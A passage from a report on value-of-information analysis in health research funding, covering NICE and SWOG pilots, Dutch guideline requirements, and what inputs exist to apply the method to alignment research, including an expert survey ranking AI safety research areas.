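Similar problems arose elsewhere in the NICE pilot. For home eye testing, nobody knew how a positive test would change a patient's chance of going to a specialist. Different assumptions about this moved EVPI for patients with better sight from £6.3 million to £30.5 million, but home testing remained cost-effective under all of them. In the flu case, most of the value came from uncertainty about patients' quality of life while ill. The value fell substantially when the analysts assumed that quality of life depended only on how long the illness lasted.

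Another problem was that trials measure how well a drug works in selected, closely supervised patients, while the NHS needs to know how well it will work in everyone else. Models that treat the two as the same understate the uncertainty. They also overstate the value of another such trial, because even a perfect result would answer a slightly different question. A study of how trial results relate to results in ordinary care could be worth more, according to the pilot report.

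Philips and colleagues found their results broadly consistent with the research recommendations that NICE's committee had made without VOI analysis. The committee had already asked for research on the drugs in patients not scheduled for a procedure to open their arteries, and on how the drugs compared with clopidogrel. The model added detail, in particular that a trial should measure deaths among patients who do not have the procedure early on. At least in this case, the committee had identified the right questions without the analysis, but it had not estimated the value of answering them, which a funder would need to know to compare this research with work on cervical screening or asthma.

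### From EVPI to study designs

Later applications also helped to design studies. In *Value of information analysis informing adoption and research decisions*, Tuffaha, Gordon and Scuffham (2016) analysed four hospital treatments for the health service in Queensland, Australia. All four looked cost-effective on existing evidence, but they called for different decisions. The service could adopt the policy of replacing drips only when there was a clinical reason, without further research. For nutritional support to prevent pressure ulcers, it was best to adopt the treatment while running a trial. For a skin glue to hold drips in place and a vacuum dressing for caesarean wounds, it was better to run a trial before adopting. The researchers also calculated the best sample size for each trial and ranked the trials by ENBS. They could not have given this advice using EVPI alone.

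Andronis, Billingham and colleagues compared value of information analysis with a payback model in *A practical application of value of information and prospective payback of research*. They applied both methods to proposals for trials in advanced lung cancer and prostate cancer, using evidence available before the funding decision. Both trials were worth funding by either method, but the estimates of their value differed.

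The invented 400-per-arm trial shows how such a difference can arise. Its VOI is £135 per patient, with a 27% chance that the result reverses the decision. In this example, half of patients currently receive the treatment, and a payback analyst expects this share to rise to 90% after a favourable result and fall to 10% after an unfavourable one. The treatment's average net benefit is about £870 after a favourable result and −£500 after an unfavourable one. The payback estimate is then 0.73 × 0.4 × £870 + 0.27 × 0.4 × £500, or about £308 per patient. About £254 of this comes from persuading doctors to use a treatment that existing evidence already supports, which a VOI analysis would class as a gain from implementation. If the analyst expected the share to move by only 10 percentage points either way, the payback estimate would fall to £77, below the VOI figure.

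The two methods might lead a funder to the same decision on a single trial but to different rankings of 20 proposals. The cancer comparison is also a weak test of agreement because both trials passed under both methods, so it doesn't show whether a funder would reject the same proposals under each.

Other work has tried to make these estimates easy enough for routine use. Tuffaha (2019) shows how to estimate a study's value for money from information in the funding application, much as the rapid method for the shoulder trial does. Tuffaha and Birch (2022), in *A pilot study to prospectively estimate the health and economic return*, compared VOI with a payback model for the Australian Clinical Trials Alliance. They took the inputs for their VOI estimates from the grant application for ARISE: Fluids, a trial of fluid treatment for septic shock.

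### Predictions and completed studies

The pilots estimated the value of research in advance, so they cannot show whether funded studies delivered it. The cervical screening case comes closest to a check, because researchers repeated the analysis after new data arrived. NICE had declined to recommend liquid-based cytology after an assessment in 2000, citing uncertainty about its cost-effectiveness. A pilot study of the method in the NHS then cost about £1.2 million up to mid-2002. EVPI fell from £28.24 to £2.80 per woman, or from £2.8 million to £0.28 million for a single group of 100,000, when researchers added the study's data and other new evidence to the model. NICE recommended the method in 2003.

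On average, a study should reduce EVPI by the study's EVSI, because the remaining EVPI is the value of the uncertainty that the study did not remove. A fall of £2.5 million for £1.2 million of research therefore looks like a good return, though the new data may not account for the whole fall because the updated model also estimated costs differently.

The original analysis was right to attribute most of the value of research to learning the extra cost of taking a sample with the new method, and the new cost estimates mattered a great deal. For screening every five years, the cost per year of life gained rose from about £1,100 to £12,700. Both figures are below the £20,000 threshold used in the analysis, so the choice that looked best in 2000 still looked best in 2003. A health system following Claxton's rule would have adopted the method at the start. The evidence mainly helped persuade NICE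 to adopt a method the first model already supported, which counts as a gain from implementation.

The PRoFESS trial, published in 2008, compared the stroke drugs directly in about 20,000 patients. It found almost the same rate of further strokes with clopidogrel as with aspirin plus dipyridamole, about 9% in each group. In 2010 NICE changed its first choice for most of these patients from the combination to clopidogrel. By then cheap generic versions of clopidogrel were on sale, whereas the pilot's model had assumed a price of £460 a year, so it is hard to say how much of the benefit came from the trial and how much from the lower price.

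A single trial could not confirm or refute an estimate of £865 million, because EVPI is an average over everything that might be true. A fair test would need many trials. If a funder ran 50 trials like the invented one, each with a 27% chance of reversing a decision, it should expect 13 or 14 reversals, give or take about three. If there were only five, that would suggest that the priors had been too wide and the estimates of value too high. The funder would also have to record, before each trial, what it would do without the results. Even then, it would learn only about the proposals it had funded, and could not tell whether it had used VOI to reject studies that would have been worth more.

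## A before-and-after test: showing the figures to a cancer trials committee

In the British pilots, researchers asked panel members afterwards whether the analysis had affected their decisions. In the United States, Carlson and colleagues tested this more directly by recording a committee's scores for each proposal before and after it saw EVSI estimates. The committee belonged to SWOG, formerly the Southwest Oncology Group, one of the networks that run cancer trials for the US National Cancer Institute. Between February 2015 and December 2016, it received estimates for nine proposed trials. It changed its scores for eight of them but did not reverse any approval or rejection.

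### Earlier American exercises

American researchers had already tried the method with groups that were not making a funding decision. *Evaluating the Potential Use of Modeling and Value-of-Information Analysis* (2011), a report for the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes two groups of nine people, one considering research on drugs for heart disease and the other research on uterine fibroids. The participants found the models helpful, but none thought a model could replace discussion and consensus.

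*Value of Information Analysis within a Stakeholder-Driven Research Prioritization Process* (2013), by Carlson, Thariani and colleagues, describes a later, larger exercise on cancer tests. Thirteen patient advocates, payers, test developers, oncologists and others ranked three laboratory tests as subjects for research, and then saw EVPI estimates. For a test that looks for mutations in a lung cancer gene, EGFR, there was about a 12% chance that the present choice was wrong. A mistake would cost about $1,600 per patient, so perfect information was worth only $33 million. For blood markers used to detect returning breast cancer, the chance was 43%, a mistake would cost $11,700 per patient, and perfect information was worth $2.1 billion. The group had ranked the EGFR test second and the markers third, but swapped them after seeing the estimates. Seven of the 13 said the analysis had changed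 their ranking, and all 13 said they would use such an analysis again.

The ranking went to SWOG's leaders as advice. SWOG later opened a trial of the same markers (SWOG, 2023). According to SWOG's *Disease Monitoring Study*, the trial began in July 2018 and had reached 95% of its recruitment target by the time screening was due to close in August 2026. But the trial tests whether the markers can guide the use of scans in patients whose breast cancer has already spread, while the exercise was about finding recurrences after the first treatment. The trial is therefore weak evidence that the ranking influenced SWOG.

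The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI) considered using VOI to set its own priorities. A draft framework in PCORI's *Workshop on Methods for Setting Research Priorities* (2012) would have used it to find important topics and left the choice between proposals to peer review. Slides prepared for PCORI noted one obstacle, the statutory limits on using cost-effectiveness and QALYs. They also noted a shortage of expertise, since three research groups had produced almost 40% of the relevant papers. PCORI then funded the SWOG pilot.

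### An estimate in under a week

Seven researchers each spent about 40% of their time for seven months on the cancer testing exercise, which cost about $250,000. SWOG's executive committee could not wait that long for each proposal. Bennette's doctoral dissertation describes how the team developed a faster version using nine proposals that the committee had reviewed between 2008 and 2013.

The faster version used a form of minimal modelling with up to three states: alive before the trial's main outcome (such as the cancer growing), alive after it, and dead. The researchers took the risks under standard treatment from each proposal's own sample-size calculation, and based the prior for the new treatment on historical success rates. Once they settled the procedure, each model took four to five hours to build, and the whole process took less than a week.

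It worked for eight of the nine proposals. The exception was a trial that would measure only survival, although doctors expected the treatments to affect quality of life differently. SWOG had already rejected that trial. Bennette argues that the difficulty was itself informative, because a trial that leaves out an important difference between treatments is unlikely to help anyone choose between them.

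Bennette also adjusted the estimates for the risk that a trial would fail to recruit. Of 787 trials that the national networks started between 2000 and 2011, 145 had recruited less than half their target. After this adjustment, the trials SWOG had approved were worth an estimated $11.3 billion in health benefits. A different set of six trials, needing about 200 fewer patients in total, was worth an estimated $26.3 billion. Choosing the trials with the highest estimates guarantees a higher estimated total, but it also tends to select estimates that are too high. More than half of the $26.3 billion came from two breast cancer trials that SWOG had rejected, and Bennette did not know why.

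### The scores before and after

In the pilot, committee members heard each proposal and scored it from 1 (best) to 5 on considerations such as scientific strength, feasibility and likely effect on patient care. They then received the estimates and scored the proposal again. The estimates valued a QALY at $150,000, assumed that results would matter for ten years, and allowed for the time needed to recruit and follow patients.

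| Cancer (patients in trial) | New patients a year | Value per patient | Value for all patients | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown primary site (600) | 15,400 | $292,360 | $16.4bn | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Breast (276) | 4,000 | $157,673 | $2.4bn | 2.75 | 2.88 |
| Bladder (616) | 25,900 | $28,422 | $2.4bn | 2.75 | 2.50 |
| Pancreatic (132) | 10,000 | $13,033 | $0.73bn | 2.50 | 2.83 |
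| Breast (60) | 1,000 | −$6,502 | −$0.03bn | 2.88 | 3.38 |
| Breast (1,000) | 1,200 | −$28,497 | −$0.07bn | 2.50 | 2.56 |
| Stomach (219) | 4,000 | −$70,840 | −$1.1bn | 2.50 | 3.40 |
| Colorectal (86) | 3,000 | −$66,106 | −$1.1bn | 2.22 | 2.50 |
| Colorectal (102) | 26,540 | −$14,654 | −$2.1bn | 3.00 | 4.00 |

Six scores moved in the direction of the estimate, two moved against it and one stayed the same. The six matches are limited evidence that the estimates influenced the scores, because seven of the eight changes were for the worse. If all eight scores had got worse regardless of the estimates, five would still have matched, since five of the estimates were negative.

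The sizes of the changes are a little more suggestive. Scores worsened by 0.55 points on average for the proposals with negative estimates and by 0.05 points for the others. But if the nine changes were shuffled at random among the proposals, a gap at least this large would appear about 8% of the time. Carlson and colleagues found no statistically significant association between the estimates and the direction or the size of the changes.

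They did find a significant difference between the proposals' rankings before and after (P = 0.03), but the test they used compares the scores themselves, so this result mainly reflects the general worsening. The order did change, however, with the bladder cancer trial rising from joint fifth to joint first and the stomach cancer trial falling from joint second to seventh. With a fixed budget, changes like these could have altered which trials were funded, but the proposals arrived over almost two years and the committee never had to choose among all nine.

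The trial for cancers of unknown primary site had the worst initial score and kept that score after the members saw the figures, although its estimated value was almost seven times the next highest. Carlson and colleagues do not explain why. This was not necessarily a mistake, because EVSI assumes that a trial will run as planned, and the members were also judging whether it could.

The main weakness of the design is that nobody rescored the proposals without seeing the figures, so members may have become more critical simply because they were taking a second look. The researchers could have tested this by showing the figures to a random half of the members, or to all members for a random half of the proposals. Voting was anonymous, so the researchers had only average scores and could not track how each member's scores changed.

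The voters may also have changed between the two rounds. If members gave whole-number scores, the number voting on the smaller colorectal trial must have differed, because no single number of voters on a committee of 16 could produce averages of both 2.22 and 2.50. Over the whole pilot, four members left the committee and three joined. Ramsey (2025) has since made the project's data public in *Structured Approach to Prioritizing Cancer Research Using Stakeholders and Value of Information*, but reanalyzing the data cannot make up for the lack of a control group.

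### How information can have a negative value

Textbook EVSI cannot be negative, and trial costs do not explain the negative figures. In the earlier work, Bennette assumed a cost of $10,000 per participant. At that price, the colorectal trial with an estimate of −$2.1 billion would cost about $1 million.

This happened because the model used one standard to predict doctors' choices and another to value the results. Most SWOG members thought that treatment decisions should depend on health benefits alone, and American doctors often decide this way. *Can value-of-information estimates help funding organizations prioritize which cancer studies to fund* (Ramsey, 2018) confirms that the simulations made this assumption. Doctors in the model adopted a new drug, whatever its price, if it was likely enough to be better for patients, which for the nine earlier proposals meant a probability of at least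 80%. But when the researchers valued the results, they subtracted the extra cost of care from the value of the health gained.

Suppose a new drug costs $80,000 more per patient than standard treatment. There is a 60% chance that it adds 0.4 QALYs, worth $60,000, and a 40% chance that it adds nothing. Doctors do not use it yet, because they require an 80% chance that it works. If a trial shows for certain whether the drug works, there is a 60% chance that they adopt it, and each patient then gains $60,000 of health at a cost of $80,000. The trial's expected value is 0.6 × (−$20,000), or −$12,000 per patient. A health system that considered the price would refuse the drug after either result, so the trial would be worth zero. If the drug cost $50,000 more than standard treatment, the trial would be worth +$6,000 per patient under either rule.

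The earlier proposals show how much drug prices can matter. A prostate cancer trial comparing two drug combinations was worth $14,700 per patient in health, at $100,000 per QALY, but −$77,300 once the model included costs. The expected gain was about 0.15 QALYs for an extra $92,000, or more than $600,000 per QALY. By contrast, a trial of more extensive surgery for bladder cancer was worth $43,800 in health and $42,000 after costs. Raising the threshold from $100,000 to $150,000 per QALY changed the value of one rejected breast cancer trial from −$0.7 billion to +$2.6 billion.

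A negative estimate therefore reflects the loss Fenwick and colleagues had described, in which a trial leads doctors to prescribe more of an overpriced drug. The loss would disappear if the price fell enough or the insurer refused to pay for the drug.

The 80% rule can also make trials look more valuable than textbook EVSI would. In the example, the drug might help and cannot harm, so doctors who cared only about expected health would already use it. The trial's whole health value, $36,000 per patient, is a gain from implementation, because it comes from persuading doctors to use the drug.

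The assumption that practice follows the result is also doubtful for many of these trials. Six of the nine, including four of the five with negative estimates, were phase II trials, which usually lead to a larger trial before doctors change what they prescribe.

### Costly drugs and rare cancers

Investigators complained that the estimates "punished" them for drug prices they did not control. Prices could change during a trial, and some new drugs had no price yet. During the development work, a slight majority of the SWOG members who gave their views thought the network should improve health regardless of cost. A slightly smaller group called this "naïve and shortsighted", and others pointed out that preventing early cancers from progressing could save money later.

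The researchers responded by reporting two figures, a "clinical" value that included only the health gained and a "comprehensive" value that also included the costs. The clinical estimates for the nine new proposals were all positive, from $0.13 billion to $16.53 billion. Reporting both values let each member choose a measure, but it also let members ignore costs altogether. Carlson and colleagues concluded that their training materials should have better explained opportunity costs, the care that other patients lose when money goes to an expensive drug.

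Specialists in rare cancers objected that multiplying by the number of patients would always favour common ones. SWOG's mission includes running trials that companies and single hospitals are unlikely to run, many of them on rare cancers, so the researchers added per-patient estimates. The 276-patient breast cancer trial and the bladder cancer trial were each worth $2.4 billion in total, but the breast cancer trial was worth more than five times as much per patient because its results would apply to far fewer people. A committee can use the per-patient figure to give rare cancers extra weight, but it needs the total to see how much health it gives up by doing so.

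Of the 12 committee members who answered the final survey, five (42%) supported adding the estimates to SWOG's reviews, five were neutral and two (17%) opposed it. Half said the estimates had helped, and one said they had got in the way. A few members took no part in the training or the evaluation and are missing from these figures, so support in the full committee may have been lower.

Nine members also rated the importance of 11 criteria at the start and end of the pilot. Their average rating for economic value rose from 3.8 to 4.8 out of 7, the only statistically significant change. Their average rating for current uncertainty about the treatment, on which the value of a trial depends, fell slightly, from 4.9 to 4.6.

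## Document reviews and interviews: how far agencies use the method

SWOG's committee saw VOI estimates only because a research project supplied them. *Use of Value of Information in UK Health Technology Assessments* (Mohiuddin, Fenwick and Payne, 2015) examined how often British analysts produce such estimates in ordinary work. It covered 512 NIHR-funded HTA reports from 2004 to 2013, of which 203 contained both a systematic review and an economic model, which together supply most of what a VOI analysis needs. Only 25 of the 203 (12%) used VOI, and only four of those calculated EVSI. The other 21 calculated only the value of perfect information, and eight of those reported EVPI only for the whole decision, not for individual inputs. The use of VOI grew over the decade, but more slowly than the number of reports.

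The count for EVSI is low partly because the regression method that cut the computing to minutes came out in 2015. The low count for EVPI is harder to explain, because calculating EVPI takes almost no extra work once a probabilistic model exists. Some analysts may have thought the calculation pointless because the best treatment was obvious, in which case a very low EVPI would have confirmed that further research had little value.

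### What analysts conclude from the figures

Thorn, Coast and Andronis (2015), in *Interpretation of the Expected Value of Perfect Information and Research Recommendations*, looked at how analysts use EVPI results. They found 86 applied studies from 1990 to 2010 that reported EVPI for a whole population. In 66 of them the authors favoured more research, in 13 they advised against it, and in seven they made no recommendation. Only seven of the 86 studies also calculated EVSI.

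The recommendations followed the size of EVPI fairly closely. Authors rarely recommended research when EVPI was below £250,000, and rarely advised against it when EVPI was above £2 million. Thorn and colleagues fitted a curve and found that a recommendation was more likely than not once EVPI exceeded about £1.48 million. This cut-off is rough, because the 95% interval for the probability at that point runs from 29% to 70%. The country, the disease and the type of funder made no statistically significant difference.

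A cut-off like this makes little sense as a rule, because studies differ so much in cost. Few authors mentioned what the research would cost, and the estimates they gave ranged from about £172,000 to £17.5 million. An EVPI of £1.48 million would easily cover the cheapest study but less than a tenth of the most expensive. Time horizons also ranged from one year to 30, so two identical treatments could have had very different EVPIs. In the invented example, perfect information arriving after six years would be worth £2.96 million, less than the £3.1 million cost of the 400-per-arm trial, so the trial could not be good value. Yet on the fitted curve, an author reporting that figure would have about a 66% chance of recommending research.

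Authors sometimes reached opposite conclusions from nearly equal EVPI estimates. One team recommended research when the EVPI was £10.7 million, and another did not when it was £10.76 million. Both could have been right if the studies they had in mind differed in cost or in how much they would reveal, but the EVPI alone is not enough to tell whether they did.

### The only-in-research framework

In 2011 NICE had not decided whether or when to use VOI, and it expected a study then under way to inform that decision. NICE's *Research Recommendations* (2011), a guide for its staff and committees, said the method might help to identify the most important gaps in the evidence but did not require its routine use. The guide instead listed criteria for ranking research, including importance to patients, relevance to future guidance, national priorities and equality. Another criterion was whether answering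 the question would be worth the expense, which is what ENBS estimates.

*Informing a decision framework for when NICE should recommend the use of health technologies* (Claxton, Palmer and colleagues, 2012) examined how NICE's approval of a new treatment can deprive later patients of better evidence. NICE often has to judge a medicine around the time it is licensed, when evidence is most limited. Once NICE approves it, the company has little reason to pay for another trial, and doctors are unlikely to think it ethical to randomise patients when the NHS must fund the medicine for everyone.

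NICE had two options between approval and rejection. It could approve a treatment while asking for more research, or it could recommend the treatment only for patients taking part in research. Claxton and colleagues reduced the choice to seven questions:

- Is the treatment expected to be cost-effective?
- Would adopting it commit large costs that the NHS could not recover?
- Does more research seem worthwhile?
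- Could that research still take place if NICE approved the treatment?
- Will other doubts, such as those about future prices, clear up with time?
- Are the benefits of the research greater than its costs?
- Are the benefits of approving now greater than the costs?

Much of this checklist comes from the theory of EVSI and of irreversible decisions. EVPI helps answer the third question, EVPPI shows what kind of research the fourth question is about, and ENBS gives the answer to the sixth. Answering the last question means comparing what patients gain from early access with what later patients lose if approval prevents the research.

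Cost-effectiveness is only the first consideration, so a cost-effective treatment may still not warrant approval. If approval would stop a valuable trial, it may be better for NICE to restrict the treatment to research, even though its expected net benefit is positive. Restriction may also be better if the treatment has large costs that the NHS could not recover, even when the trial could go ahead after approval.

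This affects what a company can charge. Suppose the invented 400-per-arm trial could take place only if NICE withheld approval for three years. Waiting for the trial would be better than approving at once if the expected net benefit were positive but below about £220 per patient. To get immediate approval, the company would have to charge about £220 less per patient than the highest price at which the treatment is cost-effective. Claxton and colleagues point out that if a treatment might be ineffective or harmful, rejection or use only in research may be right even at a price of zero.

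The researchers tested the checklist on four earlier assessments, including those of clopidogrel for acute coronary syndrome and an asthma drug for children. Existing appraisals already contained most of the information needed for the first questions, but putting a value on particular inputs took extra analysis. The question about other sources of uncertainty was the hardest to answer because it requires forecasts of prices, rival treatments and research in progress. Many possible sources for these forecasts were proprietary or restricted, and others were incomplete or did not apply to the United Kingdom.

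Claxton and colleagues also doubted that NICE's committees had the expertise to judge research designs. They suggested that the committees answer the first five questions routinely. If a restriction to research still looked possible, a new Research Advisory Committee would consider the study's cost, ethics, priority and likely completion date. Analysts would then help answer the last two questions. Under this arrangement, most appraisals would not have needed the full analysis.

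### What NICE and NIHR do now

NICE does not ask for VOI in its current manual, either in the rules on uncertainty or in those on recommending more research. The rules on uncertainty come close, because NICE wants analysts to report the probability that the treatment is not cost-effective, at £25,000 and £35,000 per QALY. Analysts may also report a "switching value", which is how far an input would have to move to change the decision. Neither figure measures how much the NHS would lose by choosing wrongly, so a committee cannot use them to tell what research would be worth.

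Before recommending more research, committees consider several points that resemble the 2012 questions, such as whether someone is likely to commission and complete the study. They may ask research funders for advice. They do not have to quantify any of these points.

For medicines, NICE has another option called managed access. The NHS pays for the medicine for a limited time, from a separate fund, while the company or others collect more data. A committee can consider this when it cannot yet recommend the medicine but the main doubts look resolvable. The conditions for managed access cover some of what an EVSI calculation would need.

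| Needed for EVSI and ENBS | NICE's conditions for managed access |
|---|---|
| Probability that the new data will change the decision | The data could support a recommendation, with no probability required |
| Gain if the decision changes | The medicine could plausibly be cost-effective at the agreed price, with no amount required |
| Number of later patients | Not a condition |
| Time until results | A reasonable period, and no more than five years |
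| Cost of the study | No "undue burden" |

These feasibility questions can rule out a study that would take too long or could never justify a recommendation, but a study that passes may still be worth less than it costs. Suppose a medicine has the same prior as the invented treatment except that its expected net benefit is −£500 per patient. The 400-per-arm trial is again worth £135 per later patient, because it might lead the NHS to adopt the medicine. But if the NHS pays for the medicine during the three-year trial, it loses an expected £7.0 million, and the better decision afterwards is worth only £3.7 million. Managed access would break even with a temporary discount of about £235 per patient, provided the company paid for the trial.

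Even that calculation assumes that managed access produces the evidence, but NICE also accepts evidence from trials that are already running or planned. If such a trial would finish anyway, managed access provides earlier treatment but no extra information. In the example, the discount would then have to be the full £500. There may be good reasons to pay more, such as a lack of other treatments, but they are separate from the value of the research.

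Managed access addresses one weakness that Claxton and colleagues identified. In 2012 NICE had no credible way to make companies carry out promised research, since withdrawing a treatment merely because a study had not happened was not considered ethical. NICE can now withdraw the guidance if a company breaks its data agreement and cannot fix the breach. A group with members from NICE, the NHS, the company and the bodies holding the data monitors each agreement. Agreements longer than two years may have an interim review.

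NICE's research recommendations then compete for money elsewhere. Under the 2011 arrangements, NICE's top priorities could skip NIHR's advisory panels and go straight to the strategy group. The two bodies are still linked, as NIHR's call for proposals *Research for Patient Benefit* (2025) invites studies that answer recommendations from NICE guidance of the past five years.

NIHR's *Development Guidance for Better Research Methods* (2025), a call for projects of up to £120,000, lists value for money as a key criterion for reviewers and committee members. Reviewers judge this themselves and can decide that a budget is reasonable without estimating what the findings would be worth. Applicants can choose to include such an estimate, as the shoulder trial team did in its successful application. This shows that the method is compatible with NIHR's process, but one successful application cannot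 show whether the estimate helped.

### The Dutch requirement

The Netherlands went further and, for some years, paid for expensive hospital drugs on condition that researchers collected more data and the national agency reassessed the drug after four years. None of five such assessments published in 2013 and 2014 used VOI, although it would seem well suited to deciding which drugs to fund this way and which data to collect.

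To find out why, researchers held three focus groups in 2014 with 13 researchers, five policy makers and seven people from drug companies. All three groups thought VOI relevant, though some participants doubted that it added much to an ordinary probabilistic analysis. The company group described a case in which decision-makers ignored a VOI analysis they had received. Some policy makers feared that nobody would use VOI if it remained optional. Participants also wanted rules on when to do the analysis, and a fixed cost-effectiveness threshold, which the Netherlands did not formally have.

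*Implementation Barriers to Value of Information Analysis in Health Technology Decision Making* (2021) reports on a later project that followed a single decision, the choice between two kinds of X-ray for the Dutch breast cancer screening programme. The options were standard digital mammography and tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image from several angles. The researchers attended the steering committee's meetings, met the analysts regularly, and discussed the obstacles they found with patients, doctors, regulators and companies. Some obstacles arose well before the VOI calculation, when people had to define the purpose of the assessment and build the economic model. The British pilots had much the same difficulty.

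The National Health Care Institute, the Dutch agency that assesses treatments, published a revised guideline in January 2024. *The New Dutch Guideline for Economic Evaluations in Healthcare* (Geuzinge, El Alili and colleagues, 2025) lists VOI among the guideline's most important changes. A supplement, *Onzekerheid en Value of Information analyses* (Knies, Feenstra and colleagues, 2024), gives the details. EVPI is now part of the standard analysis for any evaluation that uses a model. Analysts must report EVPI and EVPPI for the whole patient population over a five-year horizon, and may add other horizons if they can justify them.

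Several of these rules address complaints from the focus groups. Analysts plot the results over a range of thresholds, so the lack of an official threshold matters less. They start with the Sheffield web tool, so computing time is less of an obstacle. Ideally, they should also include uncertainty about the model's structure in the calculation. If that would take disproportionate work, they may show separate scenarios instead, but EVPI will then exclude that uncertainty.

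The fixed horizon makes figures for different drugs easier to compare, but it is a poor way to judge a particular study. Over five years, perfect information about the invented treatment would be worth about £4.5 million if it were available at once. If it took three years to obtain, only two years of patients would benefit, and it would be worth £1.7 million. The 400-per-arm trial would cost £3.1 million, which is less than the first figure but well above the second.

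EVSI and ENBS are optional, so a Dutch submission can meet the requirement without valuing any specific study. Knies and colleagues recommend them when planning further research is part of the decision, for example when the agency admits a drug for a rare disease conditionally. For most submissions, EVPI serves as a measure of the risk of deciding now. If EVPI is less than the cost of research, the agency can still reduce the risk by negotiating a lower price or limiting which patients receive the drug.

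The requirement also leaves out some medicines. According to the National Health Care Institute's *Guideline for economic evaluations in healthcare*, a company can ask for an exemption from the economic evaluation for a medicine used outside hospital if it costs less than €10 million a year in total, unless it costs at least €1 million in total and €50,000 per patient. Claxton and colleagues similarly proposed reserving the heavier analysis for cases that need it, but the Dutch test depends on spending, not uncertainty.

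*A Roadmap to the Use of Value of Information Analysis*, a November 2024 conference abstract by Grimm, Glynn and colleagues, compared the Netherlands with Australia, Canada, Norway, and England and Wales. It drew on public documents, the researchers' own experience and consultations with the agencies. Only the Netherlands required VOI in submissions, starting in October 2024. Nobody seems to have published results of the requirement yet, such as how many companies complied or whether the figures changed the agency's advice.

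### Why so few agencies use it

Some of the obstacles concern data. A VOI analysis may favour a trial that nobody can run because the disease is rare or every patient already takes the drug. Dutch policy makers also worried about uncertainty outside the model, such as how doctors would prescribe. Koffijberg, Rothery and colleagues warn in *Value of Information Choices that Influence Estimates* that the usefulness of the results depends critically on the analyst's choices and assumptions. Adding a treatment to the comparison can raise the estimated value from £20 million to £389 million, so agencies have good reason to be cautious about such figures.

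A lack of skills was a serious obstacle during the British pilots, and in 2014 the Dutch company group still complained that policy makers knew little about how to interpret the results. Faster methods have since removed much of the computing work, but they do not help a committee member judge whether a prior is reasonable.

Procedure may matter more. In England, an analyst who adds EVPI to a NICE assessment is giving it to people who cannot fund further research. NIHR's committees can fund it, but the proposals they receive usually don't include a decision model. There is little reason to calculate EVPI unless someone has to consider it at a particular point in the process.

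Attitudes are harder to separate from the other obstacles. The Dutch researchers and company representatives said that policy makers would have to accept VOI results even when they showed that more research was not worthwhile. In SWOG's final survey, more respondents were indifferent than hostile.

Low use could mean that experienced people considered VOI for 20 years and mostly decided that it was not worth the effort. Committees may reasonably prefer their own judgement to a precise-looking number that rests on a guessed horizon and a doubtful prior. They may also have found that they rarely learn anything new from EVPI. NICE's committee, for example, asked for broadly the right research on acute coronary syndrome without it.

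The other explanation is that institutions never gave VOI a fair trial. Andronis notes that calls for analytic methods grew for two decades. But most agencies did not ask for VOI, so analysts did not supply it and committees did not learn to use it. The counts from British reports fit this explanation better than the idea that agencies considered VOI and rejected it. Few analysts calculated EVPI at any time, whereas if agencies had tried it widely and found it useless, there should have been many early analyses followed by a decline.

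But a lack of demand does not show that the method would improve decisions. The studies of barriers cannot show this either, because they were designed to identify obstacles to using VOI and ways to remove them. Many of the researchers also develop or teach the method. Nobody has compared the health gains of an agency that uses VOI with those of one that does not.

If procedure is the main obstacle, a small funder of alignment research could avoid much of it by choosing its own studies and talking directly to the developers who will use the results. If the main obstacle is doubtful priors and models, the problem would be worse for that funder, because it would not have the trials and registers that health economists start from.

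The Dutch requirement should help to separate the two explanations. If the agency receives EVPI with most submissions for several years and never refers to it in its advice, institutional neglect will be a less convincing explanation. If the figures start to influence prices or conditional funding, that will be evidence that VOI is useful for managing the risk of adopting a treatment, but much weaker evidence that it is useful for choosing studies, because most Dutch submissions will not contain EVSI.

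## Surveys, forecasts and test results: which inputs exist for alignment research

For alignment research, the nearest substitutes for trial registers and hospital statistics are surveys of researchers, forecasts of AI risk and progress, and tests on AI models. Researchers collected nearly all of these data for other purposes, so a funder would first have to work out which inputs to an EVSI calculation the data can provide.

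### What experts think of research agendas

The closest counterpart in alignment research to a prior for a treatment's effect is a survey by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) collected researchers' ratings of 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security. They invited 515 people, mainly those who had written important papers in each area, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents chose the fields they knew and rated areas within them from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability.

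An area was important if solving its main problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. It was tractable if an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score out of 25.

| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
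|---|---|---|---|
| How abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

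The order means little because so few people rated each area. An average of 4.67 from three people means two gave a 5 and one gave a 4. If one of the 5s for the weapons tests had been a 4, that area would have scored 18.8 and fallen from second place to below the other four areas. Areas across the whole survey received about five ratings each on average. O'Brien and colleagues left out areas with two or fewer ratings and advise readers to treat the results as directional.

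These ratings would not provide a prior even with a larger sample. Someone who strongly agrees that a solution would "significantly reduce" the risk might expect it to remove a tenth of the risk or most of it. The spread of the ratings measures how much the raters disagree about a score, not how uncertain each rater is about what the research would achieve. The importance question also assumes that the research succeeds and that developers use the results.

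The tractability question comes closer, but work rates higher on it when people are more confident of success, whereas a study has information value only if its result is in doubt. If everyone correctly expected a test to find a monitoring tool reliable, running the test would change nobody's decision. Paying someone to build the tool could still be worthwhile, but EVSI would not include that benefit because it would come from having the tool.

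The respondents were also mostly rating their own fields, and 52 of the 53 gave at least one area 4 or more on both scales. The SWOG researchers tried to limit such optimism by sending their questions to the whole committee for a disease. The choice of $10 million and two years also matters, because a funder with more money and time might give a much higher rank to the eight areas that scored high on importance but low on tractability. These areas were either security engineering or attempts to understand models in depth.

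### Agendas that did not work out

Past results could correct for experts' optimism, as they did for cancer trials. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, by Arb Research, is the nearest thing to a register of alignment research. The reviewers sorted about 800 papers, posts and other links from the year to November 2025 into roughly 70 research agendas. They spent about two hours on each entry and asked specialists to check the drafts.

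Arb Research also lists inactive work in a "Graveyard", which has three entries: a project on adversarially robust training, an agenda called "Science of Evals", and part of Meta's research laboratory FAIR. It separately lists eight organisations and projects that were active that year but produced no public technical safety work.

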